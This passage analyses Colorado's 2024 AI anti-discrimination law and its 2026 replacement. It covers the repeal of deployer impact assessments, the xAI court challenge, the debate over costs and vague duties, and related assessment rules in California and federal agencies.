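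A deployer had to assess each system at deployment, at least once a year after that, and within 90 days after a substantial modification became available. A deployer could therefore have used a modified system on people for three months before assessing it, whereas ISO/IEC 42001 requires an assessment when someone proposes a significant change. One assessment could cover several comparable systems, and an assessment done for another law counted if it was reasonably similar.

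The deployer had to keep all its assessments and related records for at least three years after it last used the system. If the attorney general demanded them, the deployer had 90 days to hand them over, but the public could not obtain them under the state's open records law. The deployer had to publish only a summary of the types of systems it used, the information it collected and how it managed the risk of discrimination. If it discovered that a system had caused discrimination, it had to tell the attorney general within 90 days.

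Firms with fewer than 50 full-time employees did not have to do an assessment if they used the system as its developer intended and had not trained it on their own data. They did have to show consumers any similar assessment they had received from the developer, whereas customers of large firms had no right to see an assessment.

### What following ISO/IEC 42001 was worth

Deployers also needed a risk management programme. The state would consider ISO/IEC 42001, NIST's AI risk framework or an equivalent when judging whether the programme was reasonable.

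Complying with a recognised framework could also help a company defend itself if the attorney general sued. The company had to show that it had discovered the violation through user feedback, adversarial testing or an internal review, had corrected it, and otherwise complied with the framework. The text joins NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001 with "and", so a company apparently needed both unless it used an equivalent framework. Even a certified company could not have used this defence if it first learned of the discrimination from the attorney general.

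The law also presumed that a deployer had used reasonable care if it met the law's requirements, unless the attorney general showed otherwise. Neither protection applied if a rejected applicant sued under ordinary discrimination law.

### The delay and the replacement

Governor Jared Polis signed the 2024 law with reservations and urged legislators to "significantly improve" it before it took effect, according to National Law Review. In August 2025, legislators instead passed *Senate Bill 25B-004*, which moved the start date from 1 February to 30 June 2026. Another bill would have limited the law to decisions about employment and public safety and postponed it to August 2027.

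A task force convened by the governor then spent six months on a new framework, and the replacement law includes many of the task force's recommendations, according to Colorado House Democrats. Meanwhile, Elon Musk's company xAI challenged the 2024 law in federal court. On 27 April 2026, the court ordered the attorney general not to start enforcing the law, or any law amending it, until he had finished writing rules and the court had ruled in the case. *SB 26-189 Fiscal Note* (Armstrong and Vivek, 2026), an analysis by the legislature's staff, describes the order.

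Polis signed the replacement on 14 May 2026, according to the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Act Proposed Rules* (2026). The law firm Lathrop GPM gives the date as 20 May, but *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reported on 18 May that he had signed it. The replacement takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the text of the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*.

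The repeal of the old provisions also seems to take effect on that date. Read literally, the law therefore imposes the duty to assess for six months from 30 June 2026. But the court order gave deployers little reason to comply, and *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) calls the 2024 law "never implemented".

### What changed

| | 2024 law | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Impact assessment | At deployment, every year and after substantial modifications | None |
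| Preventing discrimination | Reasonable care, a risk management programme and an annual review | No separate duty; existing discrimination law applies |
| Notice before a decision | Normally given directly to the person | A prominent public notice is enough |
| Explanation of an adverse decision | The main reasons, the AI's contribution, and the types and sources of data | Within 30 days, a description of the decision and the system's role; more about the system and data on request |
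| Correction of wrong personal data | Yes | Yes, but not of opinions, predictions or scores |
| Human review | On appeal, if technically feasible | On request, if commercially reasonable |
| Records | Assessments, for three years after the last use | Proof of compliance, for three years after each decision |
| Small firms | Conditional exemption from the assessment and risk programme | No exemption based on size |
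| Recognised framework | Could support a defence | No such defence, but usually 60 days to correct a violation, until 2030 |

Under both laws, only the attorney general can enforce these duties. Developers must still tell deployers about a system's intended uses, training data and known limitations, but they no longer have to describe how they tested it for discrimination. The 2026 law also no longer covers legal services.

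However, the replacement covers more kinds of software. The 2024 law applied to systems that infer how to produce their outputs, so the legislature's staff assumed that it didn't cover most of the state's benefit systems, which follow rules written by people. The new law covers any technology that uses personal data and computation to produce an output that materially influences a decision, which seems to include systems that follow fixed rules.

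It also defines human review more strictly. The reviewer must be trained, consider the available relevant evidence, have the authority to change the decision, and not "default to the system output".

Suppose a property company in Denver uses software that gives low scores to applicants with limited English. The 2024 law would have required the company to check for this problem across all its applicants and record how it responded. Under the replacement law, each rejected applicant learns that software played a role and can ask for a review. A careful reviewer might reverse some of the rejections, but the company doesn't have to check whether they form a pattern.

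The law's sponsors argued that people denied housing or a job deserve to know which criteria counted, according to the Colorado Senate Democrats' *Senate Approves Legislation to Establish Colorado’s Regulatory Framework on Automated Decision-Making Technology*. The law does not expressly entitle them to this information, but the attorney general's proposed rules would, by requiring deployers to disclose the principal reasons for a decision. The attorney general must adopt final rules before 1 January 2027, according to his *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*.

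### The dispute over costs and vague duties

Businesses criticised the 2024 law's broad risk management duties and its impact assessments, according to Lathrop GPM's *Colorado Enacts New Law Regulating Automated Decision-Making Technology*. The audit firm BABL AI attributes the 2025 delay to businesses' concerns about complexity and about being ready in time (*Colorado Governor Signs Landmark AI Consumer Protection Bill into Law*, 2024, updated in 2026).

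Many small firms could have avoided the assessment, which weakens the argument about them. The argument is stronger for a firm with 60 employees or a smaller one that trained a system on its own data.

The clearest cost figures come from Colorado's courts, which concluded that the law would apply to software that gives people on probation a risk score and asked for seven full-time staff to comply. The legislature's budget committee gave them half a position (Armstrong, 2025, *SB 25B-004 Fiscal Note*). Neither the request nor the budget decision measures what compliance would have cost, and both cover the whole law, not just the assessment.

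Complaints about cost continued after the legislature dropped the assessment. In October 2026, the US Chamber of Commerce objected that the state had published no quantitative analysis of what the new rules would cost businesses, and asked for at least twelve months to comply after the final rules appear (Crenshaw, 2026, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*). Technology and banking groups also complained about the short deadline and possible conflicts with existing laws, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*.

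There is better evidence that the 2024 law was vague. Armstrong reports that state agencies disagreed about which of their systems and practices it covered, so a medium-sized company would probably have struggled too. But the attorney general had the power to clarify the requirements through rules, so vagueness was a stronger argument for writing those rules than for abolishing the assessment. The replacement also has vague terms, including "materially influence" and "commercially reasonable".

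Federal pressure and the xAI lawsuit gave legislators a practical reason to change the law, but no evidence about whether assessments prevent harm. President Trump's December 2025 executive order on state AI laws had criticised Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, suggesting that it could force models to produce false results.

### The case for keeping the assessment

The legislators who passed the 2024 law wanted companies to prevent discrimination, but its replacement mostly helps people after a decision has gone against them. An explanation of one decision cannot reveal a pattern across many decisions, as Reisman and colleagues argued about police stops.

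The assessments would also have helped with enforcement, because the attorney general could have asked a company what it knew about a risk and when, then checked the answer against earlier versions of its assessment. The replacement law requires companies to keep records showing that they complied with it, mainly records of notices, explanations and reviews. An applicant can still sue for discrimination, and Vivek (2026), in *Information Technology and Artificial Intelligence*, explains that courts will divide fault between developers and deployers. But the applicant may find it harder to prove a pattern of discrimination if no company was required to look for one.

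These arguments are plausible, but Colorado produced no evidence for them because the state never enforced the duty. Amsterdam's experience partly supports them, since its tests revealed bias that no single welfare applicant could have seen. But this is evidence for testing, and a Colorado company could have completed its assessment without a comparable test.

In October 2026, the privacy group EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay asked the attorney general for stronger rules under the new law. The rules can improve explanations and human review, but they are unlikely to bring back the general assessment duty that the legislature repealed.

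### Other assessment duties in the United States

Colorado's Privacy Act, which took effect in 2023, still requires companies to assess profiling that carries a foreseeable risk of unfair treatment or unlawful disparate impact. The Act does not protect people as employees or job applicants, so it does not replace the 2024 law for recruitment software.

California finalised privacy regulations in September 2025 that require businesses to complete a risk assessment before using automated decision-making technology for a significant decision, such as one about a job or a loan. Businesses have until the end of 2027 to assess uses that began before 2026. Zweifel-Keegan explains that the regulations apply only to businesses above certain thresholds, such as about $28 million in annual revenue, and to technology that substantially replaces human decision-making. An employer may therefore avoid this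 duty if its recruiters understand the technology's scores, consider other information and have the authority to overrule the scores.

The Office of Management and Budget's memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025, separately requires federal agencies to complete an impact assessment before they use "high-impact" AI, although an agency's chief AI officer can waive the requirement in some cases. The memorandum does not apply to private companies' own use of AI.
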